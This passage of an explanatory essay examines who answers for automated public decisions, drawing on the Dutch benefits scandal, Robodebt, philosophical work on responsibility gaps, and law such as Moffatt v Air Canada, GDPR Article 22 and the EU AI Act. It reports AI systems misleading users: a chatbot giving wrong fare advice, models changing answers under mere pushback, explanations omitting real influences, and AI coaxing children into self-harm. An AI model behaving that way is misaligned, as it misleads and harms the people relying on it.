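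Officials selected some parents without a model. In what the inquiries call the "group approach", they treated parents as suspects together because they used the same childcare agency. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, gives an estimate that the tax authority wrongly treated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. He describes the policy as based on a risk-detection algorithm, but a high score was only a reason to look at an application, and an official had to decide whether a mistake was fraud.

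For years, courts could have corrected the rule but did not. A parliamentary committee held hearings under oath and then published *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020). According to NL Times (2020), the committee blamed the cabinet and parliament for an "iron-clad law" that could not do justice to individual situations, and it also reprimanded judges. In October 2019, however, the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, had decided that the same law allowed proportionate repayment after all. The law's wording had not changed, so the harshness had come at least partly from how officials and judges read it, and correcting that did not require changing the software.

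DutchNews.nl (2020) reports the committee's conclusion that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part. NL Times reports its finding that Eric Wiebes, who had been in charge of the tax office, had known about the disproportionate consequences since August 2017. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, though he went on to lead the next one. Three years later, many parents were still waiting for effective compensation. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple still fighting for the return of their children from foster care.

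### Cases that came to light because they failed

Inquiries are good at establishing how a particular failure happened, because they can demand documents and question unwilling witnesses. They can't show how often such failures happen. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a survey finding that 26 American states had considered predictive tools for child welfare by 2021. Most such systems never face a public inquiry, and nobody can tell from Robodebt whether they work well, fail unnoticed or make little difference.

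Inquiries into failures can also make a common feature look like a cause. Robodebt and the Dutch tax office both processed claims in bulk under inflexible rules, but so do many tax and pension systems that people rarely complain about. To find out whether inflexible rules cause failures, researchers would have to compare systems that failed with similar ones that didn't.

It is also hard to know what would have happened without the machines. Even with paper files, the all-or-nothing rule could have ruined Dutch families. Robodebt depended more on automation, because the plan assumed 866,857 interventions, far too many for staff to examine each case's payslips. Its designers counted on that scale to save about A$1 billion. Still, the documents can't show how many false debts the department would have raised with fewer computers and the same pressure to save money.

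The Allegheny records have a milder version of this problem. Researchers learned about the fault because the county disclosed it, which De-Arteaga and colleagues say few organizations do. A county that is open about its mistakes may also train its staff better and listen to them more, so its screeners may be unusually good at catching errors.

### Seeing the case and being able to act on it

People took part in all three systems, but they had very different information and powers:

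| | Allegheny County | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could see the individual case | The screener, through the call and the records | Mainly the recipient, who knew when she had worked | An official, but without the reasons for the risk score |
| Who could depart from the result | The screener, with a supervisor's approval for mandatory flags | The recipient, if she had evidence, and tribunals one debt at a time | Almost nobody, until the courts changed course |
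| Who had to justify a position | A screener who wanted to close a flagged report | A recipient who disputed the debt | A parent who had to prove the costs |

The Allegheny screener had the relevant facts and could act on them during the same conversation. In the Dutch system, an official might see from a file that a mother had made an honest mistake, but the official rule still required her to repay all the money, so human review at that stage could not make the response more proportionate. In Australia, tribunal members could cancel a debt but could not stop the use of the method that had produced it, so other people continued to receive the same kind of letter.

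The differences in outcome don't prove that the screener's powers made Allegheny safer, because the systems also differed in other ways. Allegheny's software advised on whether to investigate, while the other two systems led directly to demands for money, and their governments had promised savings or a crackdown on fraud. But it is plausible in each case that the powers staff had or lacked affected the outcome, and the documents support this. Human oversight needs someone who can see the relevant facts, change the result and report repeated errors to a person who can change the rule. In Australia and the Netherlands, the people closest to the cases had at most some of these powers, though people in that position often take the blame when a system fails.

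All three systems also made it easier to agree with the machine than to disagree. A screener needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report but not to investigate it. Robodebt made disagreeing much harder, because it left the task to people who might have neither the old payslips nor the money for a lawyer. The Royal Commission recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear path to review, and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also asked for better ways for frontline staff to report problems. The woman in the example would have known exactly what to dispute if her letter had said "we divided your yearly income by 26", but she would still have needed to reach someone who could cancel the debt.

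## Philosophical arguments about whether a machine can be answerable

A language model could now read a letter from the woman with the false debt, discuss it with her and, if the office allowed it, cancel the demand. Philosophers disagree about whether the model would then be answerable to her. If it wouldn't be, someone else should be, and philosophers also disagree about whether there is always such a person.

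### Three kinds of responsibility

The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that people mean three different things by responsibility. He starts from mixed reactions. Someone in the later stages of Alzheimer's disease may make poor decisions about her future and still be kind, and it seems right to admire the kindness without holding her to the decisions. Shoemaker (2018), in *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins*, connects each kind of responsibility with a pair of feelings and a capacity:

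| Kind of responsibility | What people respond to | Typical feelings | Capacity it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Admiration and disdain | Lasting cares and commitments that an action can express |
| Answerability | Judgment | Pride and regret | Weighing the reasons for an action against the reasons for not doing it |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Gratitude and anger | Empathy, including taking other people's point of view seriously |

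His concept of accountability is narrower than being open to sanction or having to make amends, because a county can owe a family money without feeling anything for them.

Answerability depends on what Shoemaker calls "instead of" reasons. When a mother asks why a caseworker opened an investigation, she is also asking why the caseworker did that instead of helping with the rent. Someone who can't see any reason to help with the rent can't answer that question.

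On this view, a person can be responsible in one way and not in another. Shoemaker thinks many adults with mild intellectual disabilities are accountable but not answerable, since they can feel what they have done to someone but have trouble weighing reasons. He thinks psychopaths, who lack empathy, are not accountable, though it can still be fitting to despise their cruelty. A machine might likewise be responsible in one of these ways and not the others.

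Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejects Shoemaker's division and defends a unified account of responsibility. On her view, being responsible always means being open to a demand for justification. If she is right, a machine that can't be answerable can't be responsible in any sense.

### How a current system measures up

Two conditions for responsibility, that a person controls what she does and that she knows what she is doing, go back to Aristotle. To be answerable, she must also respond to reasons, and others must be able to make a demand of her and get a reply that counts. Some philosophers add that she must have something to lose.

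Suppose the caseworker's office lets a language model open investigations by itself and reply to parents who complain.

| Condition | A current language model | Is the shortfall a matter of degree? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | It selects among actions that the office permits and can correct some of its own errors, under instructions that people wrote | Yes |
| Knowledge | It can describe the likely effects of an investigation, but it has only the information it receives, and its explanations may omit what influenced it | Yes |
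| Responsiveness to reasons | Its answers change when relevant facts change, but also when a user merely asks "Are you sure?" | Yes |
| Standing to be addressed | It can reply to the mother, but its reply binds nobody unless the office gives it that authority | Partly, since people confer standing |
| Something to lose | Nobody has shown that a bad decision costs it anything | Probably not |

People also meet the first three conditions imperfectly, so it would be arbitrary to say that every machine fails them and every adult passes. But the model's failures matter in practice. If it drops an investigation because the mother sounded upset, and would have done so for any parent who sounded upset, it has reacted to her without taking her reason into account.

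A model cannot gain standing by becoming more accurate. The office using it would have to give it the power to close cases with binding decisions, and hold it to its stated reasons in later cases.

The last condition divides philosophers most. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that something can be responsible only if it could conceivably feel remorse and be a fitting object of punishment. They argue that people tell remorse from irritation by faces, voices and bodies, so nothing could show whether a machine shaped like a filing cabinet felt remorse.

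They concede that this account is controversial. People also judge remorse from letters and what the person does afterwards, without seeing a face. Still, an apology from a language model is weak evidence of remorse, because the model learned to write apologies from people who were sorry or said they were. The argument also bears more on punishment and anger than on answerability, because someone could give honest reasons and correct a mistake without suffering over it.

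Anger may not require as much of its target as Shoemaker thinks. He holds that anger aims to make the offender acknowledge what he did, so it is out of place towards someone who could never understand. Talbert (2016), in *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of Shoemaker's book, replies that people fittingly blame the dead, who can't acknowledge anything. Some anger may simply be a response to cruelty from another intelligent being. That would remove one obstacle to blaming a machine, but the machine would still have to be capable of cruelty, which takes more than producing a cruel result.

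*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) argues that some systems can already be responsible in the attributability sense. This is the easiest of Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility for a machine to have, if a stable set of goals counts as a character. This kind of responsibility would not help the mother much, because she could know that a system consistently puts safety above privacy, and so what to expect from it, and still have no one who must reply to her.

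### The responsibility gap as an argument

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Oimann and Tollon (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, quote his reason, that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions". The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A machine causes a harm that calls for someone to be responsible.
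2. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have known enough about it.
3. The machine learned its behaviour from data, so neither its developers nor its users had that control or knowledge.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. Nobody is responsible for the harm.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers had warned that the system might choose wrong targets, and the commanding officer had not ordered this attack. Sparrow argued that the aircraft acted independently enough to excuse them all, but that punishing it would make no sense because it can't suffer. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, since fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for deaths like these.

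Several philosophers argue that giving a person the final say is not enough for decision support to avoid the problem, even though step 3 looks false when the caseworker can refuse the recommendation.

### Following or rejecting advice without its reasons

Suppose the caseworker thinks that help with the rent would be enough, but the software recommends an investigation and gives no reasons. The software may have found a real pattern that she missed, or it may have counted the eviction against the mother without any record of the violent partner she was escaping. If the caseworker can't tell which, she controls the decision without knowing whether following the advice would protect the boy or wrong his mother, and responsibility requires that knowledge.

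*Owning Decisions* (Zeiser 2024) describes a remedy proposed by Kevin Baum and colleagues, which is to give the person the considerations that led to the system's output. These *reason explanations* would let a caseworker find out where her reasoning differs from the system's. The system may have used different facts, for instance about whether the mother is still in treatment. Or it may have used the same facts but weighed them differently, counting the treatment as a sign of danger when the caseworker sees it as a sign of recovery. She can check the record to settle a difference over facts, but if the weights differ, she has to judge which weighting is better.

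A list of influential facts may not be enough to make software answerable for a recommendation. Suppose a program recommends that a caseworker investigate a mother for neglect, and reports that it would not have done so if she had kept her flat. The eviction might have counted as evidence of neglect, or it might have cancelled a point in her favour, such as a stable home. The caseworker might accept one of these reasons and reject the other, so she needs to know which one applied.

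The stronger argument that unexplained advice is always useless goes too far. When the software agrees with the caseworker, its independent agreement can justify more confidence in her decision. When they disagree and she can't tell who is right, a good record can justify deferring to the software. If it had been right in 80 of the last 100 disagreements of this kind, she would have a sensible reason to follow it. But she could then tell the mother only that the software is usually right about families like hers. That may justify the office's policy without answering the mother's question about her own case.

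Reason explanations also help only if they accurately report the system's reasons. A false explanation could lead the caseworker to settle a disagreement that she and the system never had.

### Whose values the decision expresses

Zeiser raises a further problem that remains even if the system gets every fact right. In his example, Susan, a recruiter, values diversity and team spirit and is wary of workaholics. She uses a tool that ranks applicants, but she can't see how it weighs experience against education or diversity. If she follows its ranking, her choice partly reflects values she never endorsed. Zeiser calls this an *attributability gap*. Susan still makes the decision, but it is less her own than it would be if she understood and accepted the tool's priorities, even if those priorities happen to match hers.

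Tools that recommend an action involve the most value judgments. One system that Zeiser discusses was trained to predict which treatment doctors would choose for a patient with breast cancer, and a doctor can read its probabilities as recommendations. Reading them this way replaces the question of what the doctor ought to do with what other doctors did. A doctor who follows the system may have no way to find out how those other doctors weighed a longer life against worse side effects.

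A tool that only describes the facts leaves more of the decision to the person. If software reports that a mole may be cancerous, the doctor and patient still choose between removing it, watching it and leaving it alone. Even then, developers have made value judgments about what to measure, which data to use and which errors to tolerate. Zeiser therefore treats ownership of a decision as a matter of degree.

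He considers two other remedies. Developers could make a tool's values clear enough for the user to endorse or reject, or let each user adjust the tool to match her own values. The second remedy suits a patient choosing her own treatment, but it suits child protection badly, because two families with the same record could get different recommendations depending on which caseworker took the call.

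This shows a limit to the ideal of personal ownership. A caseworker who follows the county's manual also applies values she didn't choose, and the public often wants officials to do that. The mother has a strong interest in whether someone with the authority to choose those values did so and can defend them, but no obvious interest in whether the decision expresses this caseworker's character. In public offices, the decision may therefore properly belong to the county, provided people there know their software's priorities. Zeiser leaves open which decisions require personal ownership.

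### What people owe to those affected

Most arguments for explanation start from what the decision maker needs. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, also considers the person affected by the decision. A judge who lengthens a prison sentence because of a score she can't explain doesn't fully know what she is doing, and she can't give the prisoner the reasons he may rightly demand.

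On Coeckelbergh's view, an explanation printed by software is only material that a person can use to give an answer. A judge, for example, has to select what a particular prisoner wants and needs to know, so Coeckelbergh recommends asking affected people what kind of explanation they need. He also thinks it would probably be wrong to demand more explanation from people who use AI than from anyone else, since human officials rarely give a full causal history of their decisions. He suggests that society should consider whether to allow so much automation at all where a system acts too fast for anyone to ask why beforehand, as in high-frequency trading.

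Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that even when a machine is right and unbiased, someone sentenced to life in prison or refused payment for a life-saving treatment deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what that decision means for a human life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight and concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases.

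Susienka's argument is close to Joseph Weizenbaum's objection to computer judges and has the same difficulty, which is that some people would prefer a more accurate machine. It is more convincing as a demand on officials than as a defence of how they now work. It also allows decision support, as long as the official who uses it still takes the decision seriously as her own.

### Why a machine's statement may not be testimony

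Sparrow and Flenady apply the responsibility gap to what machines say. They rely on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats asserting something as a commitment:

1. To assert something is to take responsibility for defending it and for accepting what follows from it.
2. Machines can't be responsible for anything.
3. Machines therefore can't assert anything, and their sentences are not testimony.
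4. Their output can justify a belief only if a person vouches for it.

Brandom compares a person who says "That is red" with a parrot trained to squawk the same words whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be just as reliable, but the person commits herself to further claims, such as that the thing is coloured and isn't green, and others can criticize her if she denies them. A language model can state these further claims too. Sparrow and Flenady reply that it still doesn't stop at a red light, and nobody can hold it responsible for failing to.

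A machine's output can be good evidence even if the machine cannot give testimony. Brandom accepts that a reliable parrot's squawk is a good reason to think that something red is nearby, just as a thermometer's reading is a good reason to bring a coat. Sparrow and Flenady hold that people can rely on such instruments because somebody has already vouched for them. They allow that a long record of reliability may be reason enough to vouch for a machine. The caseworker can therefore have good reason to believe the three paragraphs on her screen.

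A caseworker who reads software-generated statements to a mother is making those claims herself, so she can't leave it to the software to defend them. If the mother disputes the account of an eviction, "the computer said so" may partly excuse the caseworker, but it doesn't support the claim. Sparrow and Flenady warn that institutions may hold people responsible for statements they never agreed to vouch for or had no means of checking. An office that gives its staff generated text to sign should therefore give them time to check it and permission to strike out what they can't confirm.

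### Whether there is a gap, and whether it matters

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that responsibility takes several forms and that people's practices for assigning it are flexible enough to cover new machines. Even if there is no proper target for blame, people can still demand explanations or changes.

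Peter Königs (2022) is more cautious, arguing that believers in the responsibility gap have not said clearly when it occurs or why it would be bad. One way to develop this doubt is to look at the decision to use a machine. A county that uses software it knows will sometimes go wrong unpredictably has accepted that risk. If the risk was unreasonable, the people who accepted it are to blame, but if it was reasonable, perhaps nobody did wrong.

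This reply defends the policy but doesn't establish who answers for the needless investigations it causes. Suppose staff alone would needlessly investigate 400 families a year, and new software reduces this to 300, including 50 families that staff would have left alone. The county has good reason to use the software, and it may be the best available. But those 50 families have been through investigations they would otherwise have escaped, even though no official misjudged them.

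Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when a machine causes harm there is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, because many people are answerable. On his account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. They may demand that he explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it, though he deserves no blame. If software drives the lorry, the engineers, testers, regulators and users may all have helped cause the accident and had duties to prevent it, so they may all be answerable.

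Shoemaker would disagree about the driver, because the accident doesn't reflect any poor judgment by the driver. But Kiener's account fits the 50 families well, since they can reasonably want an answer even if there is nobody to punish. Kiener accepts that an abundance of responsibility is hard to manage in practice, where nobody may answer for the whole outcome because each participant answers only for a small part.

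Kiener and Sparrow disagree less than their titles suggest. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that Sparrow is mainly asking who deserves punishment, while Kiener is asking who must explain. Many people can owe an explanation for a harm even when nobody deserves punishment for it. Oimann and Tollon find a deeper disagreement about what makes someone responsible. Some philosophers think that a person's capacities, such as control, settle the question, while others think that responsibility depends on people's practices of holding each other responsible. Oimann and Tollon found no author who took the second view and also believed that there is a responsibility gap.

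Defenders of the second view usually say that blame must be fitting to make a machine responsible, however many people blame it. Toddlers, for example, would not become responsible if most people began to blame them. But the machine's capacities then matter again, because they bear on whether blaming it is fitting.

John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps occur and argues in a 2022 paper that some of them are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may feel guilty for years whichever patient she treats. Danaher suggests that leaving such choices to a machine could spare people that burden and do less harm than passing it to another person.

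The doctor's relief is real, but the family of the patient who died may want someone to tell them why, and a responsibility gap leaves them with nobody to ask. Hospitals can also spare doctors the decision at the bedside by having a committee set the rule in advance. The committee's members can then meet the family, so the doctor gets much of the relief without creating a gap.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) propose that a senior officer volunteer to fill the responsibility gap by agreeing beforehand, as part of accepting high rank, to take the blame for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener (2022) rejects the idea that people can take on blame in this way but argues that they can take on answerability, even after the harm has happened. The distinction is sensible. Blaming the officer implies that she did something wrong, and her agreement can't make that true. But she can promise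 to investigate, explain and put things right, which gives the victims a reason to hold her to it.

### Whether a machine could answer as a company does

Companies and governments give reasons, apologize and pay compensation, though few people think a company has feelings. Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that machines might become responsible in the same way. He and Philip Pettit had developed an account in which an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and has the control to choose between them, and these conditions don't include consciousness.

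List and Pettit think a group can have a judgment of its own. To see why, suppose a panel of three opens an investigation only if a child is at risk and a visit would help, and votes on the two questions separately.

| | Is the child at risk? | Would a visit help? | Should the panel investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
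| The panel | Yes, by 2 to 1 | Yes, by 2 to 1 | Yes, under its rule |

A three-member panel investigates, although two of its members think it shouldn't. Adding up the members' opinions about the decision isn't enough to explain it, so it makes sense to ask the panel for its reasons. List infers that responsibility doesn't have to belong to an individual human.

The comparison with a machine depends on what else makes companies answerable:

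| | A company | A current language model |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | It owns money with which to compensate people | It owns nothing, so somebody else has to pay |
| Members | People inside it can hear a complaint, feel ashamed and change the rule | It has no members, only people outside who build and use it |
| Continuity | It keeps its records and commitments when staff leave | Many copies run at once, and a new version may not keep an old one's commitments |

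Assets are the easiest to supply. An office could set up a fund to compensate families the model harms. The fund would repair some of the damage, but the threat of losing it would influence only the people who have to refill it. Continuity is largely an engineering problem, because an office can store past decisions and require every new version of the model to follow them.

A group's human members are harder to replace. Coeckelbergh notes that even when an organization counts as a person in law, people can trace its responsibility back to human beings. The panel's decision was not simply the sum of its members' views, but A, B and C could still meet the mother, reconsider what they had said and change the voting rule. A company may not need feelings of its own because its people have them.

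One test is an imagined company that has replaced every employee and director with software. A customer it treats badly will probably look for its owners, and if it has none, she may feel that nobody is there to answer her. List could reply that this feeling is a prejudice, and that good enough software could do what the directors did. The comparison doesn't settle this dispute, but it does show that a lack of feelings at the top isn't enough to rule out a machine being answerable. List is tentative, and recommends that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or someone else has agreed to take on the liability.

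The comparison more immediately supports holding the county answerable for its software. The county already has money, records and staff who can change a rule, and it chose what the software predicts and the score that triggers action.

### The moral crumple zone

When an organization doesn't answer for its machine, people often blame the person closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, even if the operator had little control over what happened, and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

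One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. It meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, though the operators had acted reasonably on what the panel showed them.

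The 2018 death of a pedestrian in Arizona is less clear-cut. The safety driver of a self-driving Uber test car had been looking at her phone when the car hit the pedestrian. The driver was at fault for that, but an operator can deserve some blame and still receive far more than her share. Uber had designed the software to delay hard braking for a second to avoid false alarms, and it relied on one person to stay alert through hours in which she usually had nothing to do. Coeckelbergh lists the software's developers, the carmaker, Uber and the state regulator among those who might share responsibility.

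Decision support can also shift blame away from the person using it, as it may have done for the Kentucky judges. A judge has enough authority to defend a decision by pointing to the recommendation, while a junior caseworker may get the blame both for following bad advice and for overriding good advice.

To tell whether a person is being blamed fairly or used as a crumple zone, an inquiry has to ask what she could have noticed and done with the time, information and authority she had. The caseworker had until evening, had heard about the uncle herself and could have phoned the school, so she has a lot to answer for if she simply signed the recommendation. If the office had given her 60 files to clear that day and required a supervisor's approval for each override, the inquiry should direct more of its questions to whoever set those conditions.

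## How laws and courts assign responsibility for machine-supported decisions

A court usually has to name someone who must pay compensation, explain the decision or stop the practice, whereas an inquiry can question everyone involved in a bad decision. Legislators and judges have so far refused to hold the machine itself responsible, and many laws now require a person to take part in the decision.

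### Robots that pay for their own damage

In its 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study several ways of compensating people harmed by robots. The most radical was to treat the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

Parliament's reasoning resembled the argument for a responsibility gap. Existing rules made people liable if they could have foreseen and avoided a robot's harmful behaviour. Parliament feared that if a robot made its own decisions, victims would be unable to identify anyone who met this condition. But Parliament also acknowledged in the resolution that manufacturers and owners could be *strictly liable*, meaning they must pay even if they did nothing wrong. Strict liability gives victims someone to sue without making the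 robot a legal person.

A robot also has no money, so people would have to pay into a fund on its behalf. Another option in the resolution would have limited the liability of manufacturers and owners who contributed to a compensation fund. Victims might have received money more easily, but those manufacturers would have had less reason to prevent accidents.

The resolution was not binding, and in it Parliament accepted that for the time being responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in October 2020 Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

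### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* reports that a chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund. According to Business Law Today, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct page.

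Moffatt claimed C$880, the difference between the two fares, at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care, that its information was misleading, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it called "a remarkable submission" (Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v Air Canada*). The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have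 to check one part of the site against another. The total award was C$812.02, including interest and fees (Mondaq, *It was my chatbot not me*).

"Separate legal entity" was the tribunal's interpretation of Air Canada's argument, not the airline's own phrase. Calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped the airline, because a company is normally liable when an employee carelessly gives a customer wrong information.

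Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims ruling. The tribunal seems to have had no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and it did not need any to decide who owed Moffatt money. It also did not need to find out whether anyone at the airline had ever considered what the chatbot might tell a bereaved customer, so the award doesn't show this.

### The defence that California removed

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue, when sued over harm from it, that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). This rule comes from AB 316, which became law on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025) and has applied since 1 January 2026. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who introduced the bill, cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill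 that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

Suppose a clinic's software recommends sending a patient home, the doctor agrees, and the patient collapses that night. If the patient sues, neither the clinic nor the developer can avoid liability by arguing that the software taught itself to give this advice. But the patient still has to prove a case against them. A California Legislature analysis of the bill cites the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

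FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still allows the defendants to present evidence that the error was unforeseeable, that it didn't cause the injury, or that somebody else was more at fault. The clinic and the developer can therefore blame each other. They can also still use the philosophers' premise that nobody could have known what a learning machine would do as evidence about foreseeability. If the jury believes it, the patient may recover nothing.

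The EU is reducing what victims have to prove about some products. Under a 2024 directive that member states must apply by 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and manufacturers can be liable for defects even if they were not careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. A mother put through a needless investigation could recover little under it unless the distress made her ill.

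### When a score counts as a decision

Rules about compensation apply after the harm. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts how organizations may decide in the first place. Its Article 22 applies when three conditions hold together:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. It rests solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

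Such decisions are forbidden unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These rights are close to the conditions for answerability, since the mother in the invented case would get a person to talk to and a chance to change the result.

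The word "solely" seems to exempt all decision support. A German case tested this. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that scores how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also maintained that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

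In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another organization "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low.

The CJEU's main reason was that the borrower would otherwise have lost her right to an explanation of the score. SCHUFA could have refused to explain it because it had not made a decision, and the bank could not have explained it because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

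Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on the German court's account of how lenders behave. The CJEU set no percentage above which a score becomes a decision. Allegheny County's staff overrode many of the tool's automatic flags, so a similar county in Europe would probably not follow its tool in "almost all cases". A European county that produced its own scores would also differ from SCHUFA because it would both hold the formula and make the decision. The mother would at least know whom to ask, so the CJEU's main reason for its ruling would apply less strongly.

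Reliance is also only a rough guide to whether anyone used judgment. When a score is nearly always right, staff who check every case will agree with it about as often as staff who never open the file. Staff who override a score at random rely on it less, without making the families any better off.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. One change would let companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would weaken a prohibition that has limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early draft from the member states had dropped the change.

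The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 21 October 2026). Parliament is due to settle its own position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The two sides must then negotiate, and the existing Article 22 applies until they finish.

### What an explanation has to contain

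A second credit case concerned what people can learn about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was actually good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", but another court then had to work out what the firm should tell her.

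According to the press release for the judgment, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organization must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.

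If an organization claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it has to show that part to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the customer's interests against the organization's. A country may not make a general rule that exempts trade secrets from disclosure. SCHUFA could therefore no longer withhold its weights merely by saying they were secret.

This standard is hard for a language model to meet, because it can write a convincing explanation that leaves out what influenced the result. Such an explanation does not describe the procedure actually applied. A system that derives its decision from stated conditions, as VERDICT does, can meet the standard more easily.

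Neither credit ruling requires the result to be sensible. A company could truthfully explain that it rejects anyone who has moved house three times in five years. The customer would then know what to challenge, but to win she would need another rule, such as one on discrimination or accuracy.

### Article 14, duty by duty

The EU's AI Act of 2024 starts from the design of the system. Its Article 14 requires suppliers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be able to do five things, as appropriate to the risk. Applied to the caseworker's office, they would look like this:

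| What the overseer must be able to do | What it would mean for the caseworker |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that the score forecasts court-ordered removal, and notice if it has lost part of a family's history |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that she may overlook the uncle because the screen doesn't mention him |
| Interpret the output correctly | Read 17 as a group's risk, rather than a measure of this boy's danger |
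| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | Arrange help with the rent when the screen recommends an investigation |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Have a way to halt the scoring if the numbers go wrong |

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Article 26 also requires organizations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

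Some of these duties are easier to fulfil than others. An engineer can add a stop button, and an inspector can test it. Awareness of automation bias is harder to inspect and may achieve little, since warnings don't reliably stop people from deferring to a machine. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and a supplier could provide all these abilities to a caseworker who has no time to use them.

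The Act would not necessarily cover her either. Its list of high-risk uses includes checking creditworthiness and deciding who gets or must repay public benefits, but not child protection investigations. The Act might not have covered Robodebt either, even though Robodebt recovered benefits, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit and covers any automated processing of personal data, including simple arithmetic like Robodebt's division of annual income by 26.

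The oversight duties do not apply yet. Changes to the EU AI Act moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the member states confirmed a deal on these changes on 13 May 2026, and Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* gives 29 June as the date of adoption.

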